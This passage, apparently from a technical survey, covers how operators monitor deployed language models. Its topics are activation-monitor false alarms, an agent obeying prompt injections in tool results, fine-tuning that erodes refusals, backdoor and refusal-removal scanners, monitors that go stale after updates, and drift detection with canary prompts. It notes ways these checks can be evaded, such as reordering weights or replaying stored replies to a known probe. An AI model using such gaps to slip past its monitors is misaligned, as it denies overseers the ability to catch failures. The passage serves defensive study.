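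A third test produced a much larger gap. Gao had an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) read a tool result containing an injected instruction, and tried to predict from the agent's activations whether it would obey. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once at the threshold for a 5% limit, and only four at the 10% limit. Gao had planned for at least 40 such tasks and therefore treats the sample as too small for a firm conclusion.

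A high AUROC doesn't rule out such a result because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would use. Suppose 6% of normal cases score higher than every failure and the other 94% score lower than every failure. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% misses every failure.

Agents also give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a false positive rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

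1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 5% per check, a normal session has a 40% chance of a false alarm over ten checks and a 64% chance over 20. A 15% rate, like that of Min and colleagues' detector, would disrupt about 80% of normal ten-check sessions. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% per ten-check session, the operator would need a rate of about 0.5% per check.

Checks within a session are rarely independent, since a request that looks odd once may look odd each time. The true rate therefore lies between p and n × p. Gao avoids guessing the rate by calibrating on whole tasks. Each task in the agent test had ten attempts, and Gao set the threshold using the highest score among the safe attempts at each calibration task. An operator could do the same with the highest score in each normal session.

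Calibrating on whole tasks didn't guarantee the intended rate. Gao's main activation monitor for the agent test had a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but it raised one on 14 of 75 tasks (18.7%). Gao calculated that a rate at least this high would occur by chance only about 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test tasks were alike. The two sets of tasks evidently differed, even though the model and the monitor stayed the same. In a further test on web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent normal cases for calibration, too few to support even a 10% limit, so the policy set no usable threshold and raised no alarms. An operator who saw only the false positive rate of zero might think the monitor had worked.

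### Who reviews the alarms

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation monitors that Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid here because people who defend computers ask similar questions. The monitor gives each request a score. The system accepts requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a language model that reads the text.

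In their tests, the language model had to check only about 8% of requests. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars were wide. They chose thresholds that minimised a weighted mix of errors, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless requests. Google DeepMind has since deployed monitors of this kind in Gemini.

A second check would also help with the 150,000 false alarms, but perhaps not enough. Suppose it clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real alarms. Staff would still have to review about 1,500 false alarms to find 89 real failures, or about 18 alarms for each real failure. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the same odd but harmless requests confuse both, more false alarms will remain.

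Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how much a missed failure costs. Gao did not measure that cost, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through an invented customer-service system in which errors occur in 2% of queries. A missed error costs $50, and a senior employee's review of a correct draft costs $0.42. In this example, the best monitor cuts the total cost by 99.1%.

With the same prices but only 100 failures in a million requests, the best of the four thresholds in the table above is the one with a 0.1% false positive rate. At that threshold, the operator spends $420 reviewing false alarms and avoids about $3,000 in losses. At 1%, the costs and savings are almost equal. At 15%, the operator spends $63,000 on false alarms to avoid $4,950 in losses.

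If a missed failure costs more than about $4,200, however, the 15% threshold becomes the best choice, because it catches 14 more failures than the 1% threshold, which justifies the extra reviews. For an agent that might break into another company's servers, 150,000 false alarms could be acceptable. But the calculation depends on a reviewer still recognising the failure after reading 1,500 harmless requests. It also includes only the cost of review, not the disruption to users when a system withholds answers or pauses agents until the review is done.

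### Rules that name what they seek

A detector can also reduce false alarms by looking for something more specific than unusual activity. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) breaks misuse down into 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxes, and the operator writes rules that combine them. The rule for a tax scam, for example, requires both a threat and the topic of taxation, so an ordinary question about a tax return should not trigger it.

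To train the detector, they collect about 300 short texts for each element and ask the model to revise them while thinking about that element. They record the activations and train a small network on them to recognise each element in every token the model writes. A rule fires once all its required elements have appeared. They can usually appear at any point in the conversation. Running the detector adds about 0.6% to the time per token.

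Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each, they generated 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The rules detected between 86% and 100% of the misuse, with an average false positive rate of about 1% or less on these conversations. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse, using the same model's activations, had an average false positive rate of 7%, and 35% for phishing. The comparison supports their claim that a broad classifier flags harmless conversations about a subject as misuse.

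The advantage disappeared on conversations not written for the test. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot dialogues, while the broad classifier flagged 3%. On DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, the rates were 0.8% and about zero. At 8.8%, a million normal conversations would produce 88,000 false alarms. GAVEL may flag more because its rules combine elements from anywhere in a conversation, so unrelated elements have many chances to complete a rule in a long one. A shorter window might help, but it could miss scams that develop slowly.

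GAVEL's rules are easier to correct than an anomaly score. When a rule fires, the operator can see which elements and words triggered it. After an incident, staff can write a new rule from existing elements without retraining the detector. An anomaly score shows only that an input was unusual, and changing its threshold affects every kind of failure at once.

But somebody has to think of a failure before writing a rule for it. GAVEL's rule for delusional conversations fires when conspiratorial content is combined with sycophancy, emotional engagement or the model pretending to be human, and it caught about 90% of the test cases. It might have caught some of the worst conversations with GPT-4o in 2025. It would probably have missed the one in which GPT-4o praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick, because that conversation contained flattery but no conspiracy.

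## When the model is updated: do the safety training and its monitors survive?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers ran a detector on the same version of the model they had calibrated it on. But operators keep changing their models, fine-tuning them on their own data or compressing them to run on cheaper chips. These updates change the model's weights, which both refusal training and activation monitors depend on.

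### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Adding 250 examples of refusals to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data reduced its share to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

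Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that 100 Alpaca examples were enough to cause a larger loss in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At the setting that Guo and colleagues used, B and A together contain about 262,000, so training adjusts only 1.6% as many. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer:

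| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4 | 63.6 |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 57.9 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 9.1 |

The 44.8% for Llama is the most worrying result for a developer who relies on ordinary quality tests. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.6% to 65.3% in that case, and its score on a set of yes/no questions rose slightly. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples did more visible damage, lowering Llama's MMLU score to 55.0%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 2B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on school maths problems, although training on harmful data did more damage.

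Stronger safety training beforehand didn't reliably help. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on 256 extra refusal examples and another on 10,000. Neither copy then answered any of the harmful test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the first copy answered 85.7% of the harmful requests and the second answered 59.6%. The first copy ended up worse than the ordinary model.

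These numbers probably overstate the damage that careful fine-tuning would do. Guo and colleagues made five passes over the data at 2.5 times the learning rate of Qi and colleagues' main Llama 2 test, and Qi and colleagues had found that higher rates generally do more damage. Both models are also small and date from 2024, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest current models are as fragile.

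They argue that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognise a harmful request but breaks the link between recognising it and refusing. When they made the weakened models begin each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the 85.7% rate fell to 34.9% and the 59.6% rate to 2.1%. Further training on just 10 safety examples brought the rate to zero, and after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 were enough. A model is unlikely to learn to recognise so many kinds of harm from 10 examples.

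Guo and colleagues copied activations from the final layer of the intact model into the weakened one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a model computes its next word almost directly from those activations. Copying them was therefore nearly certain to copy the behaviour too.

The repair takes few resources, but somebody has to notice that the model needs it. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeTune* that this job usually falls to whoever fine-tuned the model, because the fault is in their version, not the original. Their software library compares a model's average refusal rate on seven benchmarks before and after the update. It separately counts refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

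### Scanning a model before it goes into service

Behavioural tests like these take time, and a developer can train a model to pass them. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tried to detect altered safety training from activations instead. The scanner uses 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as questions about building an explosive device at home and building a birdhouse at home. It subtracts the average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones, which gives a direction, and measures how far apart the two groups lie along it:

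Separation = (average position of harmful prompts − average position of harmless prompts) / standard deviation within the groups

If the averages are 10 and 2 and the standard deviation is 2, the separation is 4. The scanner passes a model with a separation above 3.5, issues a warning between 2 and 3.5, and rates anything lower as critical. It repeats the measurement with prompts about two related subjects, prompt injection and requests a model should refuse.

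Messenger tested 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families: seven ordinary chat models, two that had never had safety training, and five from which other developers had deliberately removed refusals. Messenger classified each model using thresholds set on the other 13, and the scanner put 10 of the 14 (71%) in the right category. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 88%. The individual scores are also imprecise, since the margin of error included the pass mark of 3.5 in 62% of the measurements.

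Two of the four errors were arguably mistakes in the labels, not the scanner. For example, the scanner rated an ordinary Mistral chat model as critical, and that model complied with 95% of harmful requests in a separate test. The other two errors were dangerous because the scanner missed unsafe models. An altered Gemma 2 9B scored 4.54 but complied with every request, and DarkIdol, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 5.45 but complied with 97%.

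To catch such cases, the scanner can also compare the direction with one stored from a clean copy of the same model. A model fails if the similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%. DarkIdol also passes this check. Messenger counts the altered Gemma as caught, but at the layer the scanner selects, the similarity is 0.83 and the separation has changed by about 15%, both within the limits. The similarity falls to 0.70 at some other layers, so the check would catch this model only if it covered more layers or set a stricter limit.

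DarkIdol also matters for accidental damage. The scanner uses the middle layers to measure whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and Guo and colleagues think this ability survives harmless fine-tuning. A model that lost its refusals through such fine-tuning might therefore pass the scan easily. This is an inference, because Messenger didn't test a model known to have lost its refusals that way.

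The scanner could still serve as a first check when an operator loads a model. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip, and the program returns a code that deployment software can act on automatically. The operator could block any model rated critical, hold back any that receives a warning, and send the rest on to behavioural tests. This would catch someone who mistakenly loads a model without safety training, but a pass would be weak evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

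### Monitoring what fine-tuning added

An operator who fine-tuned the model, or knows which model it came from, can also examine the change in the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract each weight matrix of the original from the matching one in the fine-tuned model and break the difference into simpler parts:

W(fine-tuned) − W(original) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to activations along one direction, v, and adds something to the model's output along another, u. The part's size is σ, and the parts are listed from largest to smallest. Zhong and Raghunathan expect the largest to correspond to the main behaviours that fine-tuning added. They take the u directions of the 20 largest parts from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. They record how closely the activations line up with each direction on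 normal traffic, and flag any request that falls outside the range seen so far.

The false positive rate falls as this range fills out. If a new request comes from the same traffic as the n − 1 before it, it has a chance of about 1/n of setting a new maximum on a given direction, and the same chance of a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most:

1 − (1 − 1/n)²ᵗ ≈ 2t/n

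For 1,280 directions, about 256,000 normal requests guarantee a rate of 1% or less.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on 13 models with planted backdoors. It flagged every attack on nine of them and between 44% and 99% of attacks on the other four, with false positive rates of at most 1.2%. It also flagged 36% to 95% of questions about topics that researchers had trained three other models to forget or refuse, with false positive rates of at most 1.8%. The method needs the original weights but no examples of the fault, and an attacker could evade it by reordering the numbers inside the fine-tuned model.

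Messenger's scanner classifies a whole model once, whereas this method checks every request and can catch a model that misbehaves only occasionally. But the method relies on the new behaviour being rare in normal traffic. On one model whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", it flagged only 67% of attacks, and Zhong and Raghunathan believe this is because those words were common in their calibration traffic. The method could miss lost refusals for the same reason if the calibration traffic already includes harmful requests.

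### Monitors go stale after fine-tuning

An unchanged activation monitor can stop working after a model update because the update changes the activations it uses as input. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained monitors on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, updated the models, and tested the same monitors again. The four kinds of monitor detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse.

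Five of the 12 kinds of update were forms of compression, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. The other seven involved LoRA. Duan trained three LoRA updates, for general instructions, refusals and privacy, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the original weights. The seventh was QLoRA, which is LoRA training on a compressed model. With six layers and five versions of each monitor, this produced 2,520 cases, but many are near-repeats because there were only 21 combinations of model and update.

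Duan defines a large drop as a fall of at least 0.05 in a monitor's AUROC, and an operational failure as a final AUROC below 0.70. All the monitors started at 0.75 or higher.

| Update | Cases | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| General compression to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Compression of weights only | 240 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Compression of weights and activations | 120 | 0.8% | 0% |
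| LoRA as an add-on | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Across all updates, large drops affected 57% of the cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. These averages understate the damage from fine-tuning because a third of the cases involve compression, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. After fine-tuning alone, the rate must have been at least 82% for personal information and 50% for harmful requests.

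The monitors mostly failed because the information they read had moved. When Duan trained new monitors on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. For example, if harmful and harmless requests lie two standard deviations apart along the direction that a monitor reads, its AUROC is 0.92. If fine-tuning then rotates the difference between them by 60 degrees, the requests are still as easy to separate, but only half of the difference lies along the monitor's direction, and its AUROC falls to 0.76.

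AUROC can also miss a failure, because it depends only on how a monitor ranks cases. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold will raise fewer alarms. Some monitors that passed Duan's tests might therefore need a new threshold.

### Predicting and repairing stale monitors

Checking every monitor after every update takes work, so Duan tried to predict which ones would degrade. The predictions used only what an operator knows beforehand, such as the kind of update, the layer, and how clearly the monitor separated the two classes on the old model. For a type of update missing from the training data, the predicted and actual drops in performance had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of past averages. For a model missing from the training data, the predictions were barely better than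 the table (0.67 compared with 0.64). The study covered only two models, which is too few to learn how models differ, so an operator with a new model can't yet rely on such predictions.

The repair worked better. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, calculated a conversion that made the new activations resemble the old ones, and applied the old monitor to the converted activations. In a separate set of 216 cases, 105 monitors needed no repair, and the conversion repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient, because a monitor counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC, but the recovery was often nearly complete. For example, monitors for personal information returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

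Duan ranks the possible repairs by effort but doesn't say how much money or time each takes. Conversion doesn't require anyone to label examples or retrain the monitor, and one conversion works for every monitor on the same layer. The operator needs a working copy of the old model, which a rollback also requires.

### When one update breaks both safeguards

If an update weakens a model's refusals and also makes its monitor stale, the monitor is less likely to catch the harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

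Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day. A working model answers 5% of them and a weakened one answers 75%. A working monitor misses 10% of harmful requests and a stale one misses 50%. Each safeguard breaks in 20% of updates, and the monitor is equally likely to miss a request whether or not the model answers it. The table compares safeguards that break independently with safeguards that always break together:

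| After the update | Harmful answers missed per day | Chance if independent | Chance if together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 5 | 64% | 80% |
| Only the refusals are weakened | 75 | 16% | 0% |
| Only the monitor is stale | 25 | 16% | 0% |
| Both have failed | 375 | 4% | 20% |
| Average | | 34 per day | 79 per day |

Each safeguard has the same reliability in both columns, but when the safeguards break together, the worst outcome is five times as likely and the average number of missed answers more than doubles. An operator who tested each safeguard separately and multiplied the results would expect 34 missed answers a day.

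The real relationship probably lies somewhere in between. Guo and colleagues measured refusals and Duan measured monitors, so neither shows how often one update breaks both. Qwen2.5 7B, which both studies tested, kept its refusals almost intact after LoRA training on 5,000 examples, even though LoRA training damaged many of the monitors in Duan's study. An update can also improve one safeguard while damaging the other. In Duan's repair tests, most of the damage to monitors for harmful requests came from updates meant to train safer behaviour, so an operator who strengthens a model's refusals may need to repair its monitor as well.

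The simplest precaution is to test both safeguards after every fine-tuning, before the new version receives any traffic. The operator can use behavioural tests to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and run the monitor on labelled requests to check whether it still detects harm. The operator can also add a separate model that reads only the text of requests and answers. Its weights don't change when the main model is updated, although it may still fail on some of the same requests.

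Waiting for alarms to reveal the problem is risky, because a stale monitor may raise fewer of them. This would look to the operator like a drop in harmful requests.

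## Fixed test prompts sent to live models: measuring drift in behaviour

A drop in alarms can mean that users are sending fewer harmful requests or that the monitor is out of date. Canary prompts avoid this ambiguity because the operator chooses the input. Outside researchers used the same approach in a 2023 study that made chatbot drift widely known.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered side by side through its API. They sent both versions the same questions in eight tasks, at a temperature of 0.1 to reduce randomness. Some of the largest changes were:

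| Result, in % | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime and composite numbers classified correctly | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Code that ran exactly as delivered | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Sensitive questions answered after a jailbreak | 78 | 31 | 100 | 96 |

The sensitive questions were 100 requests that a model should not answer directly. GPT-4 directly answered fewer of them than before, so it had become safer by this measure. GPT-3.5 seemed to have become slightly less safe, but its rise from two direct answers to eight could be chance, because each version gave only one response per question.

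*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour and not the loss of ability that many readers saw in it. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so the correct answer was always yes. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking for divisors. The drop in working code was also misleading, because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its programs. With the marks removed, 70% of its programs passed their tests, up from 52% in March.

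The table gives figures from a revised version of the study, which includes 500 composite numbers. The March version still scored 84%, which would be unlikely if it guessed "prime" nearly every time. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, so most had an obvious factor such as 2, 3 or 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. In March, GPT-4 could apparently recognise the easy composites but not the hard ones. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model is getting better or worse.

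The distinction between behaviour and ability matters less for a safety fix, because a model that can refuse a request for a poison but answers it anyway has failed. The flaw in the prime test still applies, though. Refusing is the right answer to every harmful canary prompt, so a model that refuses everything would pass. Like the benchmarks in SafeTune, the set therefore needs harmless requests too.

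Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary when the model has not changed. On an opinion survey, two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than random variation would explain.

Since then, unannounced changes have become harder for users to rule out, because one API name can point to different versions over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper criticises earlier drift studies, including Kirgis and colleagues' study and the GPT-4 comparison, because none states the smallest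 change it could have detected.

### Testing whether the answers have changed

A model that picks its words at random will rarely give the same long answer twice, so a different answer proves nothing. The operator needs several answers to each prompt, and a test of whether the new answers could have come from the same distribution as the old ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave this problem its name and a practical solution:

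1. The auditor collects reference answers from a version they trust, for example ten answers to each of 25 prompts.
2. Later, the auditor sends the same prompts to the live service with the same settings and collects as many new answers.
3. A program calculates how different the two groups are, beyond the variation within each group.
4. The program then mixes all the answers, splits them into two random groups many times, and repeats the calculation. If at most 5% of the random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the service has changed.

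For the third step, the similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Apart from scaling, the difference is then:

Difference = average similarity within the old answers + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

Suppose two old answers have 20 matching tokens on average, and so do two new answers. If an old and a new answer also have 20 on average, the difference is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they have only 14, it is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. The method can be used for essays and conversations because nobody has to judge whether an answer is good.

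Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages. With ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change in about three of four attempts. The changes included compressing the model and adding watermarks (hidden patterns in word choice that identify AI text). The test also had a better than even chance of detecting that someone had fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, although no prompt concerned programming.

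In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models failed the test, because their answers didn't match those from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which would explain only one or two of the failures.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on resellers that claimed to offer well-known models. The answers one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official models' answers on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts sent.

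### A one-letter prompt that detects small updates

Comparing whole answers uses many tokens and shows the auditor only which tokens the model picked, not their probabilities. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates.

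Each candidate's log probability fluctuates slightly between requests even when the model stays the same, so Chauvin and colleagues average it over several requests and compare the averages. If one candidate's average moves from −2.31 to −2.43 and another's from −3.10 to −3.02, the absolute differences are 0.12 and 0.08, and their mean is 0.10. The program compares this mean with the means from random splits, as in model equality testing.

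They tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. Some had received a single step of fine-tuning, and others had lost a small fraction of their weights or had noise added to them. The table compares it with model equality testing and with scores on 100 algebra questions. The cost per check follows from the token counts and prices they report:

| Method | Prompts | AUROC | Cost per check | Cost per year of hourly sampling |
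|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 100 | 0.88 | $0.75 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 | 0.67 | $0.33 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 1 | 0.92 | $0.0003 | $0.14 |

A check compares ten answers per prompt from each version, while the hourly sampling collects only one. The AUROC advantage over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the costs differ by a factor of more than a thousand. All three methods performed poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, the cheap form of fine-tuning that made many activation monitors outdated in Duan's study. In one small model, a single training step with LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning did.

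Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each group of 24 hourly samples with the previous 24, and counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 services, roughly one per service every 14 months. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. So nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real, or whether any affected safety. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text.

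The method also requires log probabilities. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. A provider that wanted to hide an update could recognise the one-letter prompt and return a stored copy of the old reply. An operator that monitors its own service has neither problem.

An operator usually knows when it has updated its model, but it also needs to know what the update did. On the first day of the GPT-4o rollout in April 2025, log probability tracking would probably have confirmed that the model was new without revealing anything about flattery. Tracking is more useful for detecting unintended changes, but it can miss those too. Claude's routing error of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so 24 hourly samples would most likely have missed it. The compiler bug affected the step that selects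 a token after the model has computed the probabilities, so the probabilities might have looked normal. To find out whether a safety fix still works, an operator has to send prompts that the fix was meant to handle and grade the answers. Anthropic has promised to do something similar by running evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

Repeating a test produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a daily test will raise one about every 20 days and an hourly test more than once a day. A stricter limit reduces the false alarms, but the tests may then miss a small change every time, because each one ignores the results of earlier tests.

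Sequential methods instead carry the evidence forward from one prompt to the next. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection. The operator keeps a running score, updates it after each answer, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold:

New score = the larger of 0 and (old score + evidence)

Evidence = log(probability of this result if the fix has weakened / probability of this result if the fix is normal)

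Suppose a model normally fails to refuse 1% of harmful canary prompts, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 5%. A failure is five times as likely if the fix has weakened, so it adds ln(0.05 / 0.01) = 1.609 to the score. A refusal is slightly less likely in that case, so it adds ln(0.95 / 0.99) = −0.041. One failure raises the score by about as much as 39 refusals lower it.

While the fix is working, 100 prompts produce on average one failure and 99 refusals. These would lower the score by about 2.5, but the score can't go below zero, so it stays near zero. This floor also prevents months of good behaviour from pushing the score so far below zero that a later failure would be hidden. At a 5% failure rate, 100 prompts produce on average five failures and 95 refusals, and the score rises by about 4.1.

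With a threshold of 10, the alarm comes after about 240 prompts (10 / 0.041). An operator who sends 200 a day will wait a little over a day. At the prices in the comparison above, 200 prompts of 50 tokens with answers of 100 tokens cost about 27 cents a day, not counting grading. During the wait, a service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day would answer about 480 more of them than usual.

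With a threshold of h, false alarms come on average at most once in eʰ prompts, whatever the failure rates. For h = 10, that is about 22,000 prompts, or 110 days. A closer calculation for the failure rates here gives about one false alarm in 1.5 million prompts, or 20 years. The operator could therefore lower the threshold to 6 and detect the rise after about 140 prompts, with a false alarm only about once in 140 days.

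A simpler rule would also work for a change this large. If the operator counts failures each day and investigates when there are seven or more, a rise to 5% triggers the rule on the first full day in 88% of cases, and false alarms occur about once every 230 days. CUSUM is more useful for small changes. If the failure rate only doubles to 2%, the daily rule takes about nine days on average to detect it, while a CUSUM designed for that change, with a similar rate of false alarms, takes about five.

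The score has to be designed for the size of change it is meant to detect. With the numbers in the first example, it rises on average only if the true failure rate is above about 2.5%, so a model that fails on 2% of prompts might go unnoticed for a long time. An operator can run several scores on the same answers, each designed for a different size of change, although each one adds some false alarms.

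### Why repeated prompts strain the calculation

These figures assume that results are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. This is doubtful when the prompts are fixed. Suppose the operator sends 20 different prompts ten times each, for a total of 200 a day. If a small update makes the model answer one of them every time instead of refusing, there are ten failures a day, or 5%. The score counts these as ten separate pieces of evidence that refusals have weakened in general, although they only show that the model now answers one particular prompt. If the ten failures come in a row, the seventh is enough to trigger an alarm.

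Statisticians estimate the loss of information with a simple formula:

Effective number of results = number of results / [1 + (answers per prompt − 1) × correlation]

If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the 200 results carry about as much information as 36 independent ones (200 / 5.5). The guarantee of at most one false alarm in 22,000 prompts no longer holds, and the set may miss a change that affects only a few kinds of request. Sending 200 different prompts once each is better than repeating a smaller set, though similar prompts can still fail together.

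Routing can also make the test answers depend on one another. With "sticky" routing like Claude's in 2025, a test program that sends all its prompts in one session could get 200 answers from a healthy server while other users get theirs from a faulty one. The operator should send the prompts in separate sessions, at different times and through the same route as customers' requests.

The grader has to stay the same too. If another language model decides whether each answer is a refusal, an update to that model may raise the score even though the service hasn't changed. The operator can guard against this by saving some old answers and regrading them regularly.

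Instead of using the formula, an operator can replay several months of results from a period when the service worked properly and choose a threshold that would have produced few alarms. This accounts for whatever dependence existed in those months. However, it takes time, and a major update may make the old results a poor guide.

### Failures that no prompt covers

Like pre-release tests, a fixed set of canary prompts can reveal failures only on the kinds of request that someone thought to include. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its own fixed tests, which cover known risks and selected environments.

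How serious the objection is depends on why the fix fails. If somebody changed the model, the change will often affect unrelated prompts too. When it does, the operator learns that something has changed and can look for the effect on safety. Gao and colleagues, for example, used passages from Wikipedia to detect training on code. If an outsider has discovered a new jailbreak, the model hasn't changed and will respond to the old prompts as before, so no statistical method can find the failure in those responses.

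Rotating the prompts helps catch failures on requests that nobody thought to include. Suppose a fix has failed for one in 500 kinds of harmful request. A random set of 200 prompts has a 33% chance of including an affected request, and if it doesn't, sending the same set every day will never reveal the failure. If the operator draws 200 new prompts each day instead, the chance rises to 94% after a week.

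If the prompts change each day, Tuesday's may be harder than Monday's, so a rise in failures no longer proves that the model has changed. An operator can split the test between 100 fixed prompts for comparison over time and 100 new ones for coverage. When a new prompt produces a failure, the operator can also send it to an older version of the model. If the older version refuses, an update has probably weakened the fix. If the older version also answers, the weakness existed before the update.

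If the same team writes all the new prompts, the prompts will have the same blind spots. The operator could instead sample real traffic, which contains requests the team would never have imagined, but most of these are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing at least one. To find enough harmful requests, the operator would have to select from those a monitor has flagged, which leaves out whatever the monitor misses. Copying users' messages into a test set also raises the privacy problem that slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025.

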